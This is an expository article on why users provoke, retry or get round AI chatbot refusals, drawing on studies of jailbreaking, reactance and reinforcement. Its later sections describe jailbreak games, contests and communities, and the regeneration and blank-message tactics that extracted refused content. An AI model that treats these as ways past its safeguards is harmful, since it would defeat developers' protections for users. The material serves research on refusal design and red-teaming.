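# AI refusals that users set out to provoke or overcome

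## What users can want from an AI's refusal

Most people seem to treat a refusal from an AI chatbot as an inconvenience, but some seek one out because they enjoy talking the system round or watching it object. On 4 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the software developer Simon Willison described an early case in *A new AI game*. In his game, the player starts a new chat with the prompt "Give me ideas for crimes to do". ChatGPT declines, warns that committing a crime is never a good idea, and suggests that a user who feels upset or angry talk to a friend or a professional. The player must then persuade it to supply a detailed list of crimes.

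The opening line makes the game harder. A chatbot uses earlier messages as context for its next reply, so starting with a refusal makes further refusals more likely. Willison wanted this difficulty. He gives no sign of needing the list itself, but he found working out how to get it "gloriously entertaining", and he noted that the game worked as a game only because OpenAI had put so much effort into preventing bad output.

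Jailbreaking means trying to get an AI system to produce what its rules tell it to refuse. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of people who attack language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), describes an earlier use of the word: early iPhone users jailbroke their phones to change the background image or install pirated software. That took specialist knowledge, but people can break a chatbot's rules with ordinary sentences, and anyone who can read the reply can judge whether the attempt worked. After ChatGPT's release, people filled Twitter and Reddit with screenshots of their successes.

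### The forms a refusal takes

A refusal is a reply in which an AI system declines all or part of what the user asked for. Visible resistance is a wider term for anything the user can see as opposition from the AI, including refusals, protest, anger, reluctance and leaving. *WildGuard* (2024), which presents a tool for classifying model replies, counts a reply as a refusal if it helps with some parts of a request and declines others. A reply that answers the question but adds many warnings counts as compliance, although the user may well see the warnings as resistance.

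Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, describe the forms of refusal that a general-purpose assistant tends to use. A flat refusal is a bare "I can't answer that." An explained refusal adds the reason. A redirect declines and offers another topic or task, such as general resources on a safer, related subject. Partial compliance gives general, non-actionable information in place of what the user asked for. In the version they tested, the assistant never mentions that it has left anything out, so the user may not realise it has refused.

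Other refusals come from the platform. Many services run a filter that blocks or deletes text independently of the model. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, quotes a user who complained that scenes the chatbot had played the month before were now "deleted by the filter". A platform can also let the model end a conversation. Anthropic announced in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) that two of its models could do this as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect an abusive or persistently harmful user had failed. The user can't send more messages in the ended chat but can immediately open a new one or edit an earlier message. Anthropic expected that the vast majority of its users would never notice the feature.

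The remaining forms occur mostly in companion apps such as Replika and Chai, where AI characters serve as friends, partners or roleplay partners. Character.AI is among the largest, with over 20 million active users and 18 million characters according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026). Users write a name, a description and a greeting, and the company's language model plays the character. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of the platform's young users, reports a co-founder's figure of about two hours' use a day on average.

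Characters can resist in ways that an assistant normally does not. They can be reluctant within the story. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) includes a complaint from a user who was playing a suspect under interrogation. The user's character had passed a DNA test that proved his innocence, and the interrogator replied that it was still suspicious. This kind of refusal is part of the fiction, unlike an out-of-character refusal, which concerns what the system or platform will produce. Characters can also protest. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reprints a chat with Luda, a Korean social chatbot with the persona of a female college student. The user questions Luda about her university and her height, then laughs at how short she is. The chatbot's answer ends "just go away". The user had not asked for anything forbidden, and the reply withholds very little,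 but a user would see it as resistance.

### One decision, many wordings

An AI can withhold the same thing with very different messages. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these differences with a scheme from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Linguists in this field treat a refusal as a threat to "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept, and study how speakers soften or sharpen that threat.

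The scheme has three layers:

- **Action.** The reply complies fully, complies in part or does not comply. Coders judge by what it delivers. A reply that announces a refusal and then hands over the answer counts as compliance.
- **Rationale.** A reply that does not comply may give no reason, or it may cite a lack of ability, the system's own policy, or the wrongness of the request.
- **Wording.** The "no" is explicit or left for the user to infer. Around it the reply may carry any of eleven additions, among them an apology, an expression of concern, a criticism of the request and an offer of something else.

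Suppose a user asks for a message that will humiliate a colleague. "I can't help with that" gives no reason. "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that" puts the responsibility on the company's rules. "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone" puts it on the request, and so to some extent on the person who made it. Each could open with "I'm sorry" or close with the advice that it would be better to raise the concern directly. On paper the four rationales, two degrees of directness and eleven optional additions allow more than 16,000 combinations, all of them carrying the same decision. (The terms do not map neatly from study to study. The vague, general answer that Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance would often count as non-compliance here, because Li and colleagues reserve "partial" for replies that deliver a recognisable piece of the requested output.)

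Models use a narrow part of this range. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. In 77% of cases the model replied without complying, and in another 2% a safety filter returned an error with no reply, which they call "maximally bare". Of the written refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave none. Nine in ten were explicit, over half included an offer to help with something else, and none contained a hedge. Refusals varied widely by model. 92% of GPT-4o's were bare, while 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's gave an ethical reason. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals from the OpenAI and Anthropic models of early 2024, but in only 0 to 4% of refusals from those of early 2026.

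Li and colleagues suspect that moralising refusals make some users feel shamed or provoked, and that the stated reason affects whether users rephrase the request, drop it or lose trust. They analysed only the models' responses, so these remain hypotheses. Users' reactions to a given wording probably also depend on what they wanted from the model.

### The content, the win and the reaction

Some users see a refusal as an obstacle to the content they want. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes an undergraduate who put a job-interview question to ChatGPT, asking why it was qualified to be a community assistant in a residential building. ChatGPT replied that as an AI language model it had no personal qualifications. The student reworded the request and carried on, having lost two turns. Another student wanted a comparison of two colouring-book pages, learned that ChatGPT could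 not see images, typed "dumbass" and left. The insult probably expressed annoyance at not getting an answer, though in a log it would look much like abuse for its own sake.

Some users treat a refusal as an opponent to beat. Willison's game is one example. A clearer one is HackAPrompt, a global contest described by Inie and colleagues, in which the task was almost always to make a model print "I have been PWNED". The sentence was useless in itself, but printing it had value because the contest's designers had set up obstacles, which grew from level to level. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people, most of them prominent in online jailbreaking circles, who most often pictured the model as a fortress with walls to get around and guards to bypass.

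Some users provoke refusals through reaction-seeking, which means acting toward an AI in order to see how it responds, whether or not it complies. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) summarises a chat in which a companion-app user appeared to be testing the chatbot's limits with extreme statements, and the chatbot answered with sarcasm, shock and concern. The summary mentions no request that the chatbot could have granted or denied. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* groups young Character.AI users' transgressive jokes, testing of the characters and demands for more gore under "boundary-testing play", which it treats as normal experimentation for that age. An audience can add to the appeal. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which collects over a million posts from threads on X involving the chatbot Grok, points out that public exchanges bring in motives missing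 from private ones, such as arguing for show.

One person can hold several of these aims, and they can change during a conversation. Someone who wanted only an answer may keep pressing after a refusal because of psychological reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened or removed. Distinguishing the aims is still useful because a remedy designed for one can fail for another.

Zheng and colleagues had 480 people rate replies to requests, and partial compliance cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. That helps a user who wants content and can make do with a general version of it. But the replies were written in advance, and the researchers supplied a motive with each request, so every participant acted out both benign and malicious motives. Nobody in the study was trying to beat the model or upset it. Someone who is playing to get a forbidden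 list out of the model would probably take a vague answer as a sign of progress and push harder.

Loosening the rules has a similar limit. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), a British survey, quotes a writer who ran into trouble over a gory scene in a book. Looser rules would help that writer, but a user who treats getting past refusals as a game would move on to whatever was still forbidden.

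Short, dull refusals ought to disappoint users who want a show. They also frustrate content-seekers more than any other kind of refusal does, and do little to stop determined ones. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied logs of real conversations and found one group of GPT-3.5 users for whom 41% of the messages sent after a refusal were blank. A blank message makes the model generate a new reply, and in a spot check that reply frequently contained what the model had just refused to provide. The typical refusal in this group was 62 characters of boilerplate. A longer answer that expresses concern for the user's welfare may suit a person in distress, but reaction-seekers find that concern entertaining.

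### How many users this concerns

Refusals are a small part of ordinary use, and many have nothing to do with forbidden content. In Kireyev's samples of general traffic from WildChat, a public log of conversations with a free chatbot, about 2 to 6% of replies were refusals, depending on the model. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 selected programming conversations and found that 31% contained an explicit refusal, typically because the user had asked for something the model couldn't do. The selection method favoured conversations with refusals, so this figure can't be generalised to all programming conversations. Probably most refused users want only an answer, and only a minority enjoy the resistance.

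The size of that minority is poorly known. In 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. About 58% of those who answered the question had never been refused. Of the roughly 350 who had, 231 said they had tried at least once to get the refused output anyway. Entertainment, exploring the system's limits and wanting the information were each mentioned 120 to 129 times as motives, and some people gave more than one. So about a third of the people who had been refused had at some point pushed back for fun. But the survey counted people rather than refusals, and someone who played with ChatGPT once in 2023 may have accepted dozens of refusals since then. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of these attempts, and suggest "exploring a new technology".

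Users' motives have to be inferred from what they do in the logs. Kireyev looked at what users typed after a refusal, in conversations that had opened with at least mildly risky prompts. Excluding blank messages, 58% of the follow-ups retried or rephrased the request, about 20% escalated with jailbreak-style tactics and 10% changed the subject. Retrying alone is weak evidence of motive, because 83% of follow-ups repeated or refined the request even when the model had complied. Escalation is stronger evidence, because it made up only 6.5% of follow-ups after compliance. Yet a novelist who badly wants her scene and a player who wants to beat the filter might type the same thing. The percentages also omit users who left after the refusal, and Kireyev warns that the users in both of his source datasets skew toward enthusiasts and testers.

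A user's purpose can be hard to judge even from the whole conversation. Choi and colleagues studied 609 Luda chats that users had posted to a fan forum. Human annotators had judged that about half served some testing purpose, from technical probing to sexual "taming". People post the chats they want others to see, so the proportion among all Luda users could be very different. The annotators also agreed with one another only moderately. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same task, it matched the human label 38% of the time. When it differed, it usually labelled as a test what the annotators had considered casual conversation.

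## Why being refused can make people try again

Some people repeat a refused request because the refusal annoyed them, and others because retrying has worked before. Psychologists have studied both reactions for decades, mostly in research that did not involve chatbots. How annoyed people get depends a good deal on how the refusal is worded, while the habit of retrying depends more on how often retrying works.

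### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of psychological reactance in 1966. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025), a study of environmental appeals in Switzerland, describes it as a four-part causal chain. A person feels free to do something, and then something makes that freedom harder to exercise. The person enters a state of reactance, which is unpleasant and usually angry, and tries to get the freedom back.

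*Understanding Psychological Reactance*, a research review by Steindl, Jonas and colleagues (2015), describes several ways people respond to a restriction. They may do the forbidden thing anyway, or watch somebody else do it. They may become hostile toward whoever imposed the restriction, either to get it lifted or to vent. They may also start to value what they have lost more. Most of these responses have a counterpart in chatbot use. A user whose request for a violent scene is refused might rephrase it, look for a screenshot of someone else's success, type an insult, or decide that the scene would have been the best part of the story.

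How much reactance people feel depends on how important the freedom is to them and how serious the threat seems. They also have to believe that they had the freedom. Someone who never expected a chatbot to write erotica loses little when it declines, unlike the companion-app user who complained that the filter was deleting scenes the chatbot had played a month earlier. If the theory is right, a platform that tightens its rules should provoke more reactance than one that was equally strict from the start. Steindl and colleagues also describe experiments in which people felt reactance on behalf of others after reading about a restriction, so a widely shared screenshot of a preachy refusal might annoy people who never made the request.

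Brehm thought of reactance as a hypothetical state that researchers could not measure directly. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen found a way to approximate it. They asked people whether a message had threatened their freedom to choose, whether it had tried to manipulate or pressure them, and how angry it had made them. They also had people write down their thoughts, which raters coded for counterarguments. Anger and counterarguments were so closely linked that the best statistical model treated them as a single reaction. A 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies had the same result. Much of the later research uses these questions or similar ones.

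Giving a reason for a restriction seems to reduce or delay people's reaction, but not prevent it. In one experiment that Steindl and colleagues describe, participants imagined that they were not allowed to view a flat they might have wanted to rent. Their heart rates rose immediately if they had no explanation and after a delay if they had one, perhaps because they thought about the reason first. The experiment in *Don't touch that dial* is closer to a chatbot refusal because a machine, in this case a smart thermostat, overrides the user's settings. Its roughly 500 participants reported less anger when the thermostat gave a justification for the change (1.49 on average, against 1.77 without one) and fewer negative thoughts. The evidence that a justification made them feel less threatened was weaker.

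A reason that points out the harm in a request is riskier. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) reports a pilot study in which researchers reminded people of the negative consequences of something harmful they were doing. People who were loosely committed to their goal became less willing to continue, while strongly committed people became more willing. Schumpe and Leander's explanation is that when people see that an action is bad for one goal, they infer that it must be especially good for another. The pilot is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds for chatbots, an ethical explanation would discourage people who asked on a whim and encourage those who were already determined.

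### Forbidden fruit

Reactance theory predicts that forbidding something makes it more attractive. In 1972, Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned products containing phosphates, and residents began smuggling phosphate detergent in from neighbouring counties and buying it in vast quantities. *Counterfinality*, a paper on why drawbacks can make an option more appealing, describes a survey from the time in which residents of Miami rated phosphate detergent as more effective at cleaning clothes than did residents of Tampa, where the rules had not changed. Reactance may explain the difference, but it may also be that people in Miami had now tried the alternatives and found that they didn't clean as well.

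Experiments can separate these possibilities, and the best known concern warning labels on violent television. In 1996 Brad Bushman and Angela Stack gave college students one-paragraph descriptions of invented films, some with a warning label. The label might do either of two things. It could make the film a "tainted fruit" that people avoid because it might harm them, or a "forbidden fruit" that they want because someone has told them not to have it. Wren, in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, summarises the three experiments:

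- Warnings increased interest in violent films, especially if they came from the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health.
- Warnings appealed particularly to people who scored high on a reactance questionnaire. One of its statements described a person who often does the opposite of what they are told.
- Warnings increased interest more than labels that only gave information. "This film contains some violence" is information, and adding "viewer discretion is advised" turns it into a warning, because it tells viewers what to do.

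Refusals differ in the same way. A chatbot that replies "I can't write graphic violence" describes its own limits. ChatGPT's refusals in Willison's crime game also included instructions on how players should behave. Bushman and Stack's results suggest that refusals with such instructions would make the forbidden content more tempting.

Being tempted is different from acting on the temptation, however. In *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, Bushman (1998) told 360 students they were in a taste test of full-fat, reduced-fat and fat-free cream cheese. A third saw a label giving the percentage of calories from fat, a third saw the same label with a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and a third saw no label. All the students rated how much they wanted to taste each cheese and then chose one to eat.

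The plain information label made the full-fat cheese less appealing, but students who read the warning wanted that cheese about as much as students who saw no label. Both labels led students to choose lower-fat cheese, by about the same amount. Bushman concludes that warning people "may only make them want the products more", but his data show only that the warning failed to reduce desire, and even the difference between the warning and the information label fell just short of statistical significance. The more useful result is that people followed the advice whatever they felt about it, at least when the risk was familiar and a decent alternative was on the same table.

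Other researchers have found no forbidden fruit effect. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, suspected that the earlier experiments had made the labels far too prominent. Bushman and Stack had printed theirs in capital letters surrounded by asterisks, next to a short description of a made-up film. In a British experiment from 1992, students saw a list of nine rock albums and read that one was the only album "declared legally obscene in Great Britain". On ordinary packaging, by contrast, the age rating is a small symbol in the corner, among many pictures and other text.

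Gosselt and colleagues showed 657 Dutch pupils the covers of real but unfamiliar DVDs and games, with the usual symbols where they normally appear. The age ratings made no difference to how attractive the pupils found the covers. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average score was 6.00 without an age rating, 6.02 with a rating that the pupil was old enough for and 6.01 with one that the pupil was too young for. Symbols warning of violence, sex and bad language made the covers slightly less attractive to 9- to 11-year-olds and had no effect on 13- to 15-year-olds. Even the 270 pupils who scored high on both rebelliousness and thrill-seeking showed no preference for forbidden titles.

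Gosselt and colleagues also cite a 2003 meta-analysis, which found that warnings generally made media more attractive to people between about 8 and 22. The average effect size was 0.25 among males and practically zero (0.003) among females. The meta-analysis included many of the studies with the exaggerated labels, so it can't settle the question. Together, the experiments suggest that a prohibition provokes people only if it is noticeable, and that even then the effect is modest and varies from person to person.

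A chatbot refusal is noticeable because it is usually the whole reply, and the user has just asked for the thing it withholds. In that respect it is more like Bushman and Stack's capital letters than a symbol on a DVD box. Users are also denied something, whereas nobody in the label experiments lost access to a film. Both differences should make reactance stronger. On the other hand, people choosing among twelve film descriptions had little else to go on, and may simply have inferred from the label which films were exciting. A user who has written a detailed request knows what they wanted and learns little from a refusal about how good the answer would have been.

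### Advice from a blunt, polite or hesitant chatbot

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, measured reactance to a chatbot directly. They asked 158 American adults to imagine a person about to break a sensible resolution, such as by ordering fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, or flying after learning about the emissions from air travel. Each participant had two short conversations with the chatbot, one about a personal matter and one about a matter affecting society. Participants told the chatbot what they intended to do, and it tried to change their minds in one of three styles, using the same style both times.

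The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not use a hosepipe." The polite one made suggestions and might begin by saying it respected the user's choice. The third used what Cox and colleagues call verbal leakage. It seemed to let its real opinion slip and then corrected itself, as in a reply about "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase". GPT-4o generated the advice for all three. Afterwards, participants rated each message on scales from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how it had affected their plans.

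| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers describing no change of plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers describing a decision to change | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite chatbot did best on almost every measure that matters for advice. It provoked the least anger, felt least like a threat and persuaded the most people. The direct chatbot sometimes backfired. One participant said it "made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that the algorithm was right. Still, even the direct chatbot's average anger score was below 3 out of 7, so most people were at worst mildly irritated.

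Many people found the polite chatbot dull. They called it "bland", "monotone" and "generic", and one said they would probably forget what it had told them. Some participants found verbal leakage funny or "sassy" and compared it to a sarcastic friend, and several liked that it challenged them. But it angered people about as much as the direct orders did, felt just as threatening, and made them feel guiltier than the polite version did. One participant felt so ashamed that they thought they would skip the meal.

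This experiment was about advice, and nobody in it was refused anything. Participants also took their intentions from a script, saw each chatbot message once and had no reason to try again. Cox and colleagues told the direct chatbot to leave out its reasons but left the other two free to include them, so some of the benefit of politeness may come from explanation, which also helped in the thermostat experiment. A later section describes experiments with companion apps that object when a user says goodbye. These come closer to the situation of a refused user because the researchers counted the messages people went on to send.

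Polite refusals may also be better at preventing anger than at preventing a second request. Cox and colleagues mention an earlier study of people refusing a friend's request. In that study, refusals with words such as "can", "may" and "could" came across as polite but didn't necessarily stop people from making the same request again.

### Whether the "no" is final

People seem to react differently to a restriction when they think they might get round it. In two studies reported in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told some participants that a restriction was certain to take effect and others that it might not. People who thought it was certain viewed it more favourably than a control group did, and cared less about the freedom they were losing. People who thought it might not take effect viewed it less favourably than the control group did, and cared more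 about that freedom.

One of the restrictions was a lower speed limit in cities. Laurin told the Association for Psychological Science, in *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, that there is no point in "hitting my head against the wall" over something that can't be changed. But if there is a chance of winning, she said, it makes sense for her brain to make her want the restricted thing more, so that she will fight for it. This fits Brehm's later work on motivation, which Schumpe and Leander summarise as predicting that reactance is weakest when an action is very easy or impossible, and strongest somewhere in between.

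Chatbot refusals usually fall in between. The rule may be fixed in the developer's policy, but users know that a different phrasing sometimes works, and they see reminders of this in public screenshots. However firmly a refusal is worded, it will not seem final to someone who got the answer yesterday. If Laurin and colleagues' results carry over, a system that always refuses a given request should eventually produce less resentment than one that usually refuses it, and should also give away less. One difference is that people can't test a speed limit that hasn't become law, whereas chatbot users can test a refusal by sending another message, so they may need to fail many times before they accept it.

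### Rewards that come only sometimes

How many failures it takes before people give up depends partly on how often they succeeded in the past. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes a typical experiment, in which animals or people first earn rewards for some action. One group is rewarded every time and another only some of the time, which is called intermittent reinforcement. The experimenter then stops or reduces the rewards and measures how long each group keeps going. The group rewarded only some of the time keeps going longer. Psychologists call the fading of the behaviour "extinction", and its delay after intermittent reinforcement the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

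Behaviour tends to persist longest when rewards arrive after an unpredictable number of attempts, as on a slot machine. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) contrasts this with rewarding every attempt, which teaches an action quickly but also lets it fade quickly once the rewards stop. The paper gives two traditional explanations. The first is that people who have often been frustrated just before a reward learn to carry on while frustrated. The second is that they learn that a run of failures tends to end in success, so each new failure becomes a reason to continue. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* adds a simpler explanation, that irregular rewards make it hard to tell when the rewards have stopped. Someone whose light switch has always worked will know after two or three clicks that the bulb has gone, but someone used to a loose connection will keep trying the switch.

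Many chatbots have a "regenerate" button, which replaces the last reply with a new one to the same message. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so they may refuse a borderline request on one try and answer it on the next. The user only has to press a button, and the reward, an answer, comes after an unpredictable number of presses. Kireyev's GPT-3.5 users, who sent blank messages after a refusal and frequently got the content anyway, were on a roughly similar reward schedule.

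They may have been acquiring a habit, but none of the reinforcement research above involved chatbots. *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* notes that researchers have tested the extinction effect mainly in animals. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, a study of persistence on a simulated slot machine, reports earlier findings that frequent gamblers take longer than occasional ones to stop responding after partial reward. It also cites a description of the gambling evidence as "sparse". It isn't clear whether gambling made the frequent gamblers persistent or whether they were already persistent when they started.

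Kireyev's logs can't confirm the habit explanation either, because a user who tries again after a refusal might be doing so out of habit or because they sensibly guess that another try will work. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to give one group of users a model that always refuses a harmless request and another group a model that complies at random, then give both groups a model that always refuses. If intermittent reinforcement matters, users in the second group should keep trying for longer, even those who have correctly concluded that the model has changed.

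### What a small chance adds up to

A user doesn't need any habit to find persistence worthwhile, because small chances accumulate. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened on the others. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n tries in a row all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.05, the model refuses 95% of the time, but a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the content. If the developer cuts p to 0.005, so that the model refuses 99.5% of the time, the chance over 20 tries falls to about 10%, and the average number of tries needed for a success rises from 20 to 200. To get back to a 64% chance, the user would have to try about 205 times, so a rise of 4.5 percentage points in the refusal rate turns a few minutes' work into an evening's.

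The same calculation shows why people take longer to stop trying when a model that now always refuses used to give in only occasionally. If the model used to give in half the time, five refusals in a row would have happened only about 3% of the time, so a user who gets five will soon suspect that a developer has fixed it. If it used to give in one time in twenty, 20 refusals in a row would have happened about 36% of the time, so a user who gets 20 has little reason to think that the next attempt is hopeless.

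In practice, attempts are not fully independent. As Willison noticed, a refusal that stays in the conversation makes further refusals more likely, so repeating a request in the same chat should do worse than the formula predicts. Regenerating removes the refused reply, which makes the attempts more independent. A user who rewrites the request each time may do better than the formula, because they can learn from each failure. Some requests, though, have no chance of succeeding. An average refusal rate of 95% could mean that every request succeeds one time in twenty, which would make retrying worthwhile, or that one request in twenty always succeeds and the others never do, in which case retrying would not help.

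### When to stop

Whether the odds justify another try also depends on what the user gets out of failing. The following is a simple illustration with invented numbers. Let V be the value of success to the user, g the enjoyment of being refused, and c the cost of a try in time and effort. A try brings V with probability p and g with probability 1 − p, so the user continues as long as

pV + (1 − p)g > c.

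Suppose a user values a success at V and a refusal at g, each attempt takes effort c, and p is the probability of success. If g is smaller than c, the user gives up when p falls below a break-even value of (c − g)/(V − g). With V = 10 and c = 1, the break-even value is 0.10 for a user who gets nothing from a refusal (g = 0) and about 0.022 for one who finds refusals fairly entertaining (g = 0.8). A user whose enjoyment of a refusal outweighs the effort of provoking it (g = 1.2) continues even if p is zero.

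| Enjoyment of a refusal (g) | Break-even p if a try costs 1 | Break-even p if a try costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.022 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | none: the user always continues | 0.091 |

At p = 0.05, the user who only wants the content has already stopped, but the fairly entertained user is still trying. At p = 0.005, the fairly entertained user stops too, and only the third user continues. So consistent refusals deter people who only want the content and people who enjoy the contest a little, but not someone whose enjoyment of a try outweighs the effort it takes. Only a duller refusal, which lowers g, or a try that takes more effort, which raises c, will stop that person.

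Reactance raises V in the inequality, because people value a thing more when someone takes it away. If an irritating refusal raised V from 10 to 25 for the user who gets no enjoyment from refusals, the break-even p would fall from 0.10 to 0.04, so at p = 0.05 this user would keep trying instead of stopping. At p = 0.005, the irritation would have to raise V above 200 to keep the user trying. Tactful wording therefore matters most for a system that complies fairly often when users retry. If a system almost never complies, irritating refusals probably have little effect on whether users retry.

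For players, V may depend on p, because beating a filter is more of an achievement when few people can do it. If V rose from 10 to 100 as p fell from 0.05 to 0.005, the product pV would stay at 0.5 and the stricter filter would not deter them. It is hard to say how common such players are. Most would presumably get bored eventually, but the inequality leaves this out because it assumes that every refusal is equally enjoyable.

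In principle, a developer could easily make it harder to try again by removing the regenerate button after a refusal, adding a delay or limiting the number of messages. But these measures would affect everyone, including a student whose innocent question was refused by mistake. An attractive alternative works in a similar way, because a user who keeps trying has to give it up. Schumpe and Leander recommend offering people another route to the same goal, and describe research in which thrill-seekers became less willing to support political violence when they saw a peaceful but exciting way to pursue the same cause. The alternative has to serve the user's actual goal. If someone asks a chatbot for a bomb recipe because they want to beat its refusal, an offer to explain the history of chemistry won't satisfy them, but a legal hacking contest might.

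Duller refusals take up less of innocent users' time, though those users may dislike them, and developers who train their models on user ratings have a reason to avoid them, as a later section explains. Cox and colleagues treated boredom as a drawback of politeness, since an adviser wants to hold people's attention, but boredom is useful when someone is provoking refusals for fun. Polite wording might lower both V, by causing less anger, and g, by giving the user less to enjoy. Verbal leakage, in which a chatbot stammers, lets an opinion slip and corrects itself, would be the worst choice because it gives the user something to play with.

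## Jailbreaking as a game and a community

Some people who keep trying after a refusal do it for sport, and many of them share their results. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) profiled Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who treated ChatGPT's refusals as puzzles. He told Metz that getting an answer the model would otherwise withhold felt "like you just unlocked that next level". Albert ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could submit prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. His newsletter on jailbreaking gained several thousand followers in about two months.

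Jenna Burrell, of the research nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that people like Albert belong to a tradition that goes back at least to the 1950s, when hobbyists worked out how to manipulate the telephone network. She thought much of what she saw was playful, and that jailbreaking gave people a sense of control over a new technology. No one has a good count of how many people take part. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier research that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, but a community might have a dozen active members or thousands who only copy prompts.

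### The early enthusiasts

The fullest account of why people jailbreak AI models is still the interview study by Inie and colleagues. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The participants included research scientists, a game designer, students, a professional penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't men, and only four agreed to an interview.

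The interviews produced almost 27 hours of video, and many participants shared their screens to demonstrate an attack while thinking aloud. The researchers labelled more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into a theory of the activity. Instead of exact counts, they use "most" for more than 14 people and "many" for 7 to 13.

Most participants attacked models simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Another wanted a fight scene between two fictional characters but got a story in which they discussed their feelings and hugged, which the participant found "a lot more entertaining". Curiosity was another common motive. One person described wondering whether a model would do a particular thing, then going through an hour or two of trial and error in "a sort of a trance state".

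Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models in public. One wanted people to see that the safeguards would fail as soon as they faced a clever opponent, so that nobody would trust AI companies' assurances that their systems were under control.

Outside rewards also mattered, but less. Some participants tested models for a living, and one hoped to be hired to do it. Many mentioned the social credit for contributing something valuable or getting a reaction online. One had gone viral with ChatGPT's version of the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, which perhaps 100,000 people saw. That request breaks no obvious rule, so people presumably liked the result because it was funny, not because it overcame a refusal.

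Inie and colleagues separate these motives from the goals people set themselves, which fall into three groups:

- **Games.** The player picks something that the model should not say and tries to make it say that. Targets included cannibalism, tax evasion and Willison's list of crimes. One participant challenged friends and family to play.
- **Content to share.** Some people wanted material for posts, blogs or art. For a former improvisational comedian, publishing the results and answering the people who responded were part of the play.
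- **Finding risks.** Hobbyists as well as professionals looked for security holes, bias, toxic language and falsehoods, so that developers would not build them into later systems.

Jailbreaking was a social hobby. One participant estimated that "at most like a dozen people on Twitter" were really active, and compared their group chats to improv, with everybody playing with the same idea over and over. People were careful to credit one another. Developers updated their models constantly, so a prompt that worked one day could fail the next, and this kept the game going. Most hobbyists spent 15 minutes to an afternoon on each attack.

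These people are not representative of jailbreakers in general. The researchers studied only people who shared their work openly, and defined the activity as non-malicious. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot in private for sexual content or help with fraud would not have been in the sample.

*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes another motive. Some people try to jailbreak suspicious social media accounts to show that a language model is running them. These users may not care what the output says, as long as it shows that a model wrote it.

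### Play among ordinary users

Two studies covered users beyond the enthusiasts. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2025), in *Interrogating AI*, randomly sampled 372 posts from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. They classed 201 (54%) as playful, meaning the user was enjoying the interaction itself rather than trying to get something done. Only 47 described practical uses, and the other 124 didn't describe any use of ChatGPT.

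Most of the playful posts had nothing to do with breaking rules. Users asked ChatGPT for its opinions, for nonsense stories and for impressions of famous people. Two of the six types come closer to the subject of refusal:

- **Challenging (37 posts).** Users tested what ChatGPT could do, often with language or maths problems that it got wrong. In 12 of these posts they kept going until it reached a limit. One user asked for shorter and shorter descriptions of the United States until ChatGPT apologised and said that it couldn't shorten the description any further.
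- **Tricking (27 posts).** Users deceived ChatGPT, mostly to get round its restrictions. One persuaded it to write a hate letter to its own developer, which it signed "Hatefully yours, ChatGPT".

Tricking accounted for about 13% of the playful posts and 7% of the whole sample. In the challenging posts that pushed ChatGPT to a limit, a refusal could be the goal. For example, the user who wanted the shortest possible description of the United States won when ChatGPT gave up.

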